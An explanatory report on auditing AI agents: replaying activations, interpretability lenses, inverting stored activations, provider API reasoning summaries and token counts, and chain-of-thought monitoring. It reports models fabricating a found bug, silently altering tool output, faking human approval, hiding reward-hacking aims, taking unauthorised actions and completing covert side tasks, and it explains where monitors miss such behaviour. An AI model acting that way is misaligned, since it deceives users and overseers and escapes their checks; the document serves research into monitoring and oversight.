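The order of the sums can also depend on how much of a sequence the server processes at once. When the model writes its 1,000th token, the results for the first 999 are already in the cache. In a replay, the server may process all 1,000 together. So a replay can produce slightly different numbers even on an idle server.

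To see how much this affects text, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always chose the top-scoring token, so in theory every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

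The researchers then rewrote the three operations that add up long series of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Thinking Machines Lab says a different chip or software version can still change the results, so a replay that has to match bit for bit also needs the original hardware and software.

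These differences prevent an engineer from recovering a run by generating it again, but they affect a replay from logged tokens much less. If the log contains "New York City", the engineer feeds in "New York City" even if the model now gives a slightly higher probability to "Queens". Rounding still changes every vector slightly, but it can't change the text being replayed.

The Feynman test doesn't measure how large the shifts are, but another experiment in the same study gives some idea. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, one program usually generates the answers and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens, which is very close to a replay. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. In a training run that corrected for the mismatch, the gap stayed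 around 0.001 with occasional spikes. When both programs did their arithmetic in the same order, it was exactly zero. The experiment used one small model in one training set-up and compared output probabilities, not activations, but it suggests that a replay normally comes close to the original computation.

A concept that was strongly present in the original activations should still be present when they are recomputed, but a borderline result may flip. If an auditor's detector raises an alarm at 0.500 and the original score was 0.501, the replay might score 0.499 and raise no alarm. A mismatch in the last few digits is not a sign that someone has altered the log.

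### From numbers to concepts

A successful replay gives the auditor 10,000 unlabelled numbers for each layer and token. By the data processing inequality, these numbers contain no information beyond the weights and tokens that produced them. But if someone can interpret them, they show intermediate steps that nobody could realistically work out by reading the text.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. It starts from the question of how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the vectors at the last layer. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, holds the answer for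 one prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes whatever is peculiar to any one of them:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. To read a recovered vector, the auditor multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's last step, which converts the result into a score for every token. The J(ℓ) matrices are the same for every run, so someone can compute them once and use them on any replay.

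One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this word or merely associating it with the prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that represented "spider" with the equivalent for "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. So the words the lens lists are often part of how the model reaches its answer.

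They also used the lens on transcripts from the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. It listed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another transcript, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without mentioning it, and the lens listed "secret" just after the wrong output. An auditor could search the lens's output from a long replay for words like these to decide which passages to read closely.

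These individual examples don't show how often the same words appear in innocent runs. A test with a comparison model is more informative. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". In a model trained without the hidden aim, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens, an older method that works the same way but without the averaged matrix, found neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

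Anthropic has also looked for signs of concealment with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation vector into a small number of active features, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the output and picked out the important ones.

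Earlier versions of Mythos Preview took unauthorised actions while carrying out tasks for users. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. TechRadar reports that these internal signals didn't always show in the model's responses. If so, a monitor with only the responses would sometimes have missed them. But a label such as "strategic manipulation" is a researcher's description of the texts where a feature tends to be active, and nobody outside Anthropic can check that description without access to the model.

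Gurnee and colleagues compare their lens with the other main ways of reading activations:

| Method | What the auditor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one concept chosen in advance | May detect information that the model holds but doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many features that nobody had to choose in advance | Expensive to train, and someone has to interpret each feature |
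| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | Misses many concepts that have no one-token name |
| Free-text description by another model | Sentences about the activation | Costly, and the description may be made up |

### What a list of words leaves open

The lens can list the same words when someone is trying to deceive the model and when the model is deceiving someone else, and only the transcript shows which is happening. During a test of Opus 4.5, an auditing program gave the model fabricated search results, and the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing them. The lens also listed "fake" and "fraud" in one of the Opus 4.6 transcripts, where the model got a sub-agent to approve its action and then passed this off as a person's approval.

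Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. If the auditor found "late" and "Arden" in the supplier agent's activations, the auditor could not tell from these words alone whether the model was relying on the March note or disregarding it as out of date. The auditor could find out more by replaying the step with "late" suppressed and checking whether the model's preference for Brook weakened.

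The researchers ran an experiment of this sort on Sonnet 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive. Without intervention, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed a group of concepts such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, which the original transcripts alone could not have established. The model still refused in most runs without that recognition.

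A word's absence from the list is much weaker evidence than its presence. In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage, keeping the lines about the same width. It did this correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it for the width of a line. The model was therefore using information about the width in a form that the lens didn't pick up. The part of the activations that the lens can describe accounts for no more than 10% of their variance. Anthropic says that this part isn't involved in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

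According to the paper, a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass it. The lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers make no sense to the researchers, who haven't worked out how common these are. An auditor who finds "late" just before the model chose Brook has a good lead, but the March note may still have decided the order even if the word doesn't appear.

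Researchers outside Anthropic can test the lens on models with published weights. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, reproduces a small example on one in its explainer *J-Space*. For a closed model, only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can produce the activations.

### Stored activations can disclose the prompt

Since a replay depends on many things surviving, an operator may prefer to save the activations from a few important steps. This creates a privacy risk, because someone who has the activations and the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the text that produced them.

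Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors. The theorem covers the usual type of transformer, in which no position depends on later ones. It assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, that training uses a finite number of gradient descent steps of limited size, and that the network consists of real-analytic (very smooth) functions.

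The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and looks at the squared distance between their vectors, r, as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the last position copy information from the place where the two prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the vectors coincide. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

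Someone could still build an exception on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The theorem also doesn't cover quantisation, which stores the weights at reduced precision to save memory. So the researchers also tested real models. They compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, and only a distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a match. Tests on quantised models found no matches either.

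*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are invertible only if their inputs are restricted, for example to sequences of real tokens, which are a tiny fraction of all possible input vectors. Without such a restriction they aren't invertible, because many of their operations can give the same output for different input vectors. Invertibility on real tokens is therefore compatible with the common view that transformers throw information away.

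The theorem applies to exact numbers, but computers round the numbers they store, so one stored vector can't guarantee the recovery of a long context. At two bytes a number, a vector of 10,000 numbers holds 160,000 bits, while a sequence of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 1.7 million bits to specify. Some sequences of that length must therefore share a last vector after rounding. Nearly all of the possible sequences are gibberish, so this doesn't mean that two real prompts are likely to share one.

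Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method avoids this problem by using the vectors from every position at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the model's computed vector matches the stored one, then repeats this for each later token. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V attempts, and far fewer in practice because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on quantised versions of two larger models, so small numerical differences don't necessarily prevent recovery. It is still not known whether the text can be recovered efficiently from the last vector alone.

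A monitor can therefore use activations to distinguish cases that look the same from the output. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell some system prompts apart by GPT-2's output. If the theorem holds for GPT-2, those prompts still produced different activations, and a monitor with the activations and the weights could tell which one the model had received. Saved activations could also replace a lost system prompt or a missing chain of thought.

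An operator can't make a log anonymous by deleting the text and keeping the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words and should protect the activations as they would the text. They mention a leaked key-value cache as one way an outsider might obtain this data. If the provider gave the auditor the weights and the activations from the supplier agent's run, the auditor could read Arden's and Calder's confidential quotes as well.

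## What does a model provider's interface show to an outside customer?

The furniture manufacturer has neither the weights nor the full chain of thought needed for a replay, so it can only use what the API returns. When the supplier agent looks up Brook's certificate, the API returns a tool call, usage figures for billing and, depending on the settings, a short summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return much the same information to customers. The table is based on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Anthropic's *Thinking* as they stood in November 2026, and on Google's guide as it stood in September 2026, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series but not Gemini 4.

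| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text and tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full chain of thought | No | No | No |
| Reasoning summary | If the customer asks for it | If the customer asks for it; by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models | If the customer asks for it |
| Encrypted reasoning | By default when OpenAI doesn't store the response | With each block of reasoning | With tool use on Gemini 2.5; possibly with any part of the reply on Gemini 3 |
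| Token counts | Total output, and reasoning separately | Total output, including the reasoning | Answer and reasoning separately |
| What only the provider has | The readable reasoning, for as long as it keeps it, and the means of decryption | The same | The same |

By default, OpenAI, Google and the newer Claude models give customers no readable reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a string of 600 characters that he couldn't read. Better logging on his side would not have helped, because the reasoning text had never reached his machine. A customer who switches summaries on will get them only for later calls.

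Customers who ask for reasoning summaries don't always get them. OpenAI confirmed in a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that its older o3 model sometimes left the summary out, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests usually do. A customer, JD42, reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one of the summary settings had stopped producing any text. According to Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"), a summary can be empty because the customer didn't ask for one, the model reasoned too little, or the content was a type that has no text summary.

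A blank summary is therefore not evidence that the model didn't reason. Recent Claude models decide whether a request needs reasoning. If the model skips it, the response has no reasoning block. An empty block means the model wrote reasoning and Anthropic withheld it. The manufacturer can tell these cases apart only if its harness saves empty blocks and no other software removes blank fields from the log.

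### What a summary leaves out

At Anthropic, a separate model summarizes the agent's reasoning. The reasoning model never receives the summary, which therefore has no effect on what the agent does next.

The supplier agent might have dismissed the March note about Arden as too old to matter, then chosen Brook for its certificate. Or it might have chosen Brook because of the note, then looked for a more respectable reason. The summary "Compared delivery records and safety certificates, and chose Brook" is accurate in both cases. If the summarising model is equally likely to write it in either case, the customer can't use it to tell why the agent chose Brook.

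Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable, because there are far fewer possible texts of 100 tokens than of 3,000. Which differences disappear depends on the summarising model. A summary can easily lose the order in which ideas came up, the options the agent considered and dropped, and passing remarks. In most runs of the blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 noted that the scenario was a test, and that remark mattered to its behaviour. In a long chain of thought about three quotes, a similar remark might take up half a line, and a summary of how the agent compared the quotes could leave it out without being inaccurate.

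Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but it gives no measurement with the claim. Which ideas are key also depends on the reader. A programmer fixing the harness wants to know why a tool call failed, while an auditor may want to know whether the agent ever mentioned its spending limit.

A summary can also contain something that the reasoning didn't. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, and the 74-word summary of the model's reasoning includes a thought about mentioning some of the city's charm. That thought may have been in the reasoning, or the summariser may have added it. A customer can't tell which, because it can't compare the summary with the original reasoning.

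The data processing inequality implies that the best possible monitor cannot do better with summaries alone than with the full text they came from. But real monitors have limited time, and an auditor with one afternoon might learn more from the summaries of forty runs than from the full reasoning of two.

Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. The updates are for the person watching the agent, while the reasoning is the model's own working. If the customer asks for summaries, updates and reasoning arrive in the same form, without labels. An auditor who reads "Brook's certificate is current, so I'm placing the order" then can't tell whether it comes from the reasoning or an update. In November, Anthropic was still testing a setting that shows only the updates. An auditor who uses it knows that each text is an update but sees none of the reasoning. The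 updates also arrive as summaries, usually a sentence or two long.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

A request to run a tool ends the API call, and the model needs its earlier reasoning when the tool's result goes back in a new call. OpenAI's Codex receives an encrypted copy of that reasoning for this purpose, and Anthropic and Google use similar blocks. The harness saves each block and returns it unchanged with the rest of the history. The customer isn't meant to read the blocks, but its harness can't simply discard them, since Google Cloud returns an error if a required block is missing. OpenAI also lets a customer store each response with the company and refer to it by an identifier, in which case the customer's own log may contain only the identifier.

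A saved block could be a much better record than a summary because it contains the full chain of thought, which a replay requires. But the manufacturer can use the block in an investigation only if the provider still has the key and agrees to open it.

A log can contain reasoning blocks that the model never received. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 receive no reasoning from earlier turns, even if the customer sends it, but the GPT-5.6 models do. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also removes a block if someone has edited the history before it. The response includes which rule applied and may include the reason for a removal, so a harness should save those fields too. Anthropic's API drops some blocks without returning an error.

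The field for reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, can also mislead an auditor. OpenAI lets customers change the setting in the middle of a conversation, but the responses still show the original value. If the manufacturer logged only responses, its record could show "low" for a step that ran at "high".

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could read such blocks back. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords, in 315,320 blocks from public repositories. Developers who publish their agents' logs can't read the blocks, so they can't check them for secrets first. The safe course is to protect a saved block as carefully as the plain text. Anthropic now limits blocks from its newest models to the account that produced them or a linked account, according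 to its documentation.

### What a token count can show

The hidden reasoning also appears on the bill, because all three providers charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from OpenAI's o4-mini to a word problem. The bill was for 2,950 output tokens, of which the customer could read 326. The other 2,624 were reasoning.

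The hidden share can be even larger. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token on four OpenAI models, so customers couldn't see 96% to 98% of the tokens the models generated. Those models are now old, and the ratio depends heavily on the task.

OpenAI and Google show customers the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's customers can estimate it by subtracting the tokens in the visible text from the total, but the remainder also includes any part of a progress update that the summary left out.

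A count is useful for comparing runs. If the supplier agent usually uses about 400 hidden tokens to choose whom to look up but used 9,000 on Tuesday, the choice may have been harder, the quotes may have been longer, or someone may have raised the effort setting. The auditor can check the last two in the manufacturer's own files and then decide whether to examine Tuesday's run more closely. If the model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens but may receive no answer, and the count can be the only sign of what happened.

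A monitor can learn very little about the content of the reasoning from its token count. A whole number from 1 to 32,768 can carry at most 15 bits of information, while specifying one sequence of 2,624 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 44,500 bits. Real text is much more predictable than random tokens, but even at one bit per token, the reasoning would carry about 175 times as much information as the count can.

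### Can anyone check the count?

The customer cannot independently check the token count the provider reports. Sun and Wang's group at the University of Maryland treat this mainly as a billing problem. They cite a benchmark run on o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, and estimate that a provider that misreported the hidden tokens by 30% could have gained over $12,000. They present no evidence that any provider does this. A monitor needs to know whether a sudden jump from 400 tokens to 9,000 is real.

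One approach is to estimate how much reasoning an answer should have taken. This is difficult, partly because the same model can reason for different lengths on the same question. In Sun and colleagues' tests, simple neural networks gave an acceptable estimate less than half the time, even though an estimate only had to be within 25% or in the right one of roughly ten ranges.

Wang and colleagues did better by training small language models to predict the number of hidden tokens. Their system, PALACE, takes the question and the answer, classifies the question by field, and makes its prediction using a module trained on that field. It flags the provider's figure if it is too far from the prediction. In the result they highlight, 63.81% of the predictions were within 33% of the true number.

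For the ship problem, any estimate from 1,758 to 3,490 would have counted as correct, so a provider that added a fifth to one bill would easily escape notice. Over thousands of bills, random errors partly cancel out, which makes a consistent exaggeration easier to detect, provided the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

An auditor can use PALACE without access to the hidden text of the call under audit, but the provider must release examples with the question, the full reasoning and the answer, and guarantee that they came from its own model. Wang and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, both of which have public reasoning. They had no such examples from the closed models the method is meant for.

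The other approach asks the provider to commit itself to a particular hidden text without showing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, describe how this would work:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. For every token, it computes a fingerprint from two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the token and of its block. The auditor chooses the model that computes them.
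2. The provider hashes each fingerprint, which turns it into a short code that would change if the fingerprint did. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. It gives this last code, the root, to the auditor.
3. The customer picks some tokens at random. The provider reveals their fingerprints and the neighbouring codes on the way up to the root.
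4. The auditor recomputes the root. If it doesn't match, the provider has changed something since step 2.

The arrangement in step 2 is called a Merkle tree, and it keeps each check small. For the ship problem, the tree would have room for 4,096 tokens, the next power of two above 2,624, so checking one token would need only 12 neighbouring codes.

A matching root shows that the provider committed to a text of a certain length, but the provider could have padded it. CoIn therefore also uses two small neural networks, one to score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and one to score how relevant the block is to the answer. The audit begins with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each, and the customer can check more blocks if the scores are poor.

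At best, CoIn detected inflated token counts 94.7% of the time, while revealing under 40% of the embeddings and under 4% of the tokens. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate fell to 40.1%. These tests used data from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues, who include several of the researchers who developed CoIn, add that it misses padding that repeats genuine reasoning, and that a provider in control of the whole process can choose what it exposes.

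CoIn therefore needs much more from the provider than PALACE does. The provider has to compute the embeddings, build the tree and answer questions about it, and both sides have to trust the auditor. Establishing that the advertised model did the reasoning still takes separate checks.

Even with an accurate count, the manufacturer would learn little about why its agent chose Brook. CoIn's second network comes closest to examining content, since it scores whether a block of reasoning is relevant to the answer. But reasoning based on either the March note or the certificate would be relevant to an order with Brook, so an audit could confirm all 9,000 tokens whichever one the agent relied on.

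### Token probabilities

Some APIs have returned the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, and these can reveal something about the model itself. A model's last step multiplies a vector h, which has as many numbers as the model is wide, by a matrix W called the output layer. The result is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, "Arden", "Brook" and "Calder", where the rows of W are [1 0], [0 1] and [1 1]. The score for "Calder" is always the sum of the other two. Someone who collected many lists of scores, such as (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7), could see that only two of the three numbers vary independently and conclude that the model's width is 2. With enough lists from a real model, the number of independent directions among them also equals the width. Probabilities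 serve nearly as well as scores, because their logarithms are the scores minus a constant.

In 2024, researchers used this property to infer the width and the output layer of commercial models. They could recover the output layer only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix S, W h = (W S)(S⁻¹ h), so W S and S⁻¹ h give the same scores as W and h. They could not recover the earlier layers. In the 120-billion-weight model from the replay calculation, with a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the output layer would have 1.28 billion weights, or about 1% of the total.

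That work is now mostly out of date. In 2025, Sun and colleagues described a type of commercial API that hides both the model's reasoning and its token probabilities. The response format in OpenAI's guide still has a field for token probabilities, but it is empty in the example. Withholding this information protects the provider's model, but it also removes evidence that monitors could use, such as the entropy measure that helped Mason and Anand identify invented answers.

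A customer who can't see the probabilities can instead run the same step repeatedly. If the harness kept Tuesday's history and its encrypted blocks, and the provider still offers the model and accepts the blocks, each run can start with Tuesday's earlier reasoning in place, although nobody at the manufacturer can read it. The provider's sampling rules limit what these runs can reveal. Anthropic's recent models don't allow changes to the sampling settings, and by default they draw only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. If a token that would have led the agent to Calder had a probability of 0.5% and fell outside that group, the manufacturer would never see it, however many times it ran the step.

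## How much does a record of written reasoning add to a record of actions?

Suppose the provider agreed to give the furniture manufacturer's auditor the full chain of thought behind Tuesday's order. The auditor already has the tool calls, their results and the e-mails the agent sent. Researchers measure what the reasoning adds by giving the same kind of monitor different parts of the record for a set of runs, usually the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both together. They then compare how often the monitor is right in each case. "Actions" normally include the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls.

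The gain from the reasoning is a difference between two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with actions and reasoning − accuracy with actions alone

In the earlier table of eight equally likely reasons, a monitor that knew only which supplier the agent picked could guess the reason correctly 25% of the time. A chain of thought that truthfully stated the reason would raise this to 100%, a gain of 75 points. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) instead defines uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. By that definition, the uplift in the example would be 87.5 points, but a monitor could gain 12.5 of those from the choice of supplier alone.

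Extra text can make a real monitor less accurate, although an ideal monitor would simply ignore whatever didn't help. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* describes a "less-is-more effect", in which language models sometimes detect sabotage less well when they have more information about the agent. One remedy is to have the monitor extract the relevant material before judging it. In one set of coding tests, the detection rate with this method was 16.8 percentage points higher than with the next-best method, though elsewhere it sometimes did only about as well as the alternatives.

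### How far a record of actions goes

An outside monitor can often tell that an agent is failing at its task. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* uses its 31 measures of the log and its repeated queries to try to detect, partway through a task, whether a web agent has already made the error that will cause it to fail. The researchers collected 2,183 runs by five models on two sets of web tasks. The 31 measures alone gave an AUC between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the model and the tasks. The repeated queries alone, ten at every step, gave between 0.62 and 0.79. A rival method that needs internal signals such as token probabilities scored between 0.63 and 0.86 on the four models that supplied them. For this purpose, a customer loses little when a provider withholds the probabilities.

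In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, clicked it again, and soon afterwards spent fourteen steps cycling through the same three items on the page. The measures of the log changed most at the repeated click. The repeated queries showed a change two steps later, when ten requests for the next move produced seven different targets.

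A manufacturer can't work out from an AUC how many failures the monitor would catch. When the researchers allowed it to stop at most 5% of successful runs by mistake, the best versions caught just under a quarter of the failing ones. When they allowed up to 20%, the best versions caught about 44%. Some of the 31 measures also use text that the agent shows alongside its actions, so a monitor with only clicks and page responses might do worse.

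The supplier agent's run had none of these symptoms. Its tool calls worked and the order went through, and both would have happened whether the agent chose Brook because of the March note or because of the safety certificate. A monitor could judge from the actions that the task was going well without knowing why the agent preferred Brook.

### The same agents with their reasoning hidden and shown

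Reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for detecting reward hacking than reading its actions and outputs alone, OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work properly. The researchers used one language model to monitor another, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, during coding tasks. GPT-4o could do the monitoring even though it was weaker than the model it monitored. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended more work on the method, while acknowledging that it misses some misbehaviour.

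Reward hacking is only one thing a monitor might look for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the result.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the agent took.
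- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a property that someone can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

An intervention test comes closest to answering Arden's question. The manufacturer could run copies of the agent with and without the March note. If deleting the note moved orders from Brook to Arden, the note had influenced the orders, and the manufacturer could then test whether a monitor can find that influence in the reasoning.

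OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean² (the square of a geometric mean), which is the share of real cases the monitor finds multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that finds 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. There were exceptions, notably Scruples, a test for reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI warns that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests, so the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in ordinary use.

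*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent research organisation METR, provides figures for this comparison. Each agent received a main task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and an unrelated side task that it had to complete without attracting attention. The monitor, another language model, received the main task and the transcript but not the instructions for the side task. It gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger an alarm.

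Monitors that could see GPT-5's reasoning caught on average 80% of the runs in which it had completed the side task, compared with 52% for monitors that couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 78% with the reasoning and 72% without it. These are the corrected numbers from July 2026. METR's introduction still gives GPT-5's gain as more than 50 points, which is what earlier versions of the data showed.

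METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain why the gain was smaller for Claude. Claude's actions also exposed it more often, which may have left less for the reasoning to add. METR can't separate these explanations, and it cautions that the two models' figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different selections of runs. Someone with Claude's full reasoning could settle this by giving monitors both the full text and the summaries of the same runs.

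The test was also small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. METR notes that even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the 5% threshold falls. The agents had no special preparation for hiding their side tasks, and most behaved quite suspiciously.

As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run in which the agent had to install and run a security tool, because that takes several visible steps. It tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning, such as counting the odd numbers in a short list, and then only had to write a brief answer. The actions in those runs are almost the same as in innocent ones. Written reasoning should therefore add the most when a monitor is looking for things that barely show in the actions, such as an agent's reason for choosing between two acceptable suppliers.

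In METR's test, including the reasoning also made some transcripts too long for the older monitors to take in, and METR counted each of these failures as a suspicion score of 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this way on 23% of all the runs it received.

### Asking the agent afterwards

A monitor can supplement the agent's original reasoning by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI tested this by questioning the model after it had answered, with the original prompt, reasoning and answer still in its context. One question was whether the model had meaningfully used a hint it had been given. Follow-up questions generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further.

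Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning that the model wrote before replying. Monitors that saw only the replies gained less, and OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in what they tell the user. The manufacturer can restore Tuesday's context and ask the agent whether the March note mattered, but it is at a disadvantage because only the provider could read the new reasoning in full. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls these results preliminary.

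### Three ways for a reason to be missing

Suppose the March note did decide the order, but the auditor finds no mention of it in the reasoning on file. This could have happened in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| What happened | In the supplier agent's run | What might recover the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the reason, but nobody logged it | The reasoning discussed the note, and the manufacturer saved only a summary | The full text, if the provider still has it |
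| The reason influenced the answer, but the model didn't write it | The note tipped the balance, and the reasoning discussed only certificates | Running the step again with and without the note |
| The model did the work in its activations, without text | The model requested Brook's certificate straight after reading the quotes | A replay, if someone can interpret the activations |

Logging more text helps only if the model wrote the reason down. More logging is still worthwhile because the gaps in existing records can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the model through the ordinary user API, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

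Reasoning is called unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from monitorability. Unfaithful text can still be monitorable. If the supplier agent wrote "Arden was late in March, but the certificate matters more" when the late delivery had mattered more, the text would be unfaithful, but a monitor checking whether the March note played any role would still find it.

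OpenAI names a 2025 study of faithfulness by Anthropic researchers as one inspiration for its own intervention tests. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, cite the study for the finding that a model's reasoning can conceal the factors that decided its answer. METR replied to the study in August 2025 with the article *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

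Both can be right, because they concern tasks that depend on written reasoning to different degrees. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning, so it can easily fail to mention the hint. But it may be unable to carry out a plan with many dependent steps without writing intermediate results. An auditor who finds no mention of the March note has therefore learned little, since a model can easily take a single remark about a late delivery into account without writing about it. If the model needs text to work out an elaborate scheme to send orders to Brook over several months, the absence of any written trace would be stronger evidence against such a scheme.

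### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. As part of the evidence, OpenAI ran the December 2025 tests, with some additions, on both models. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor, and OpenAI varied what the monitor could see.

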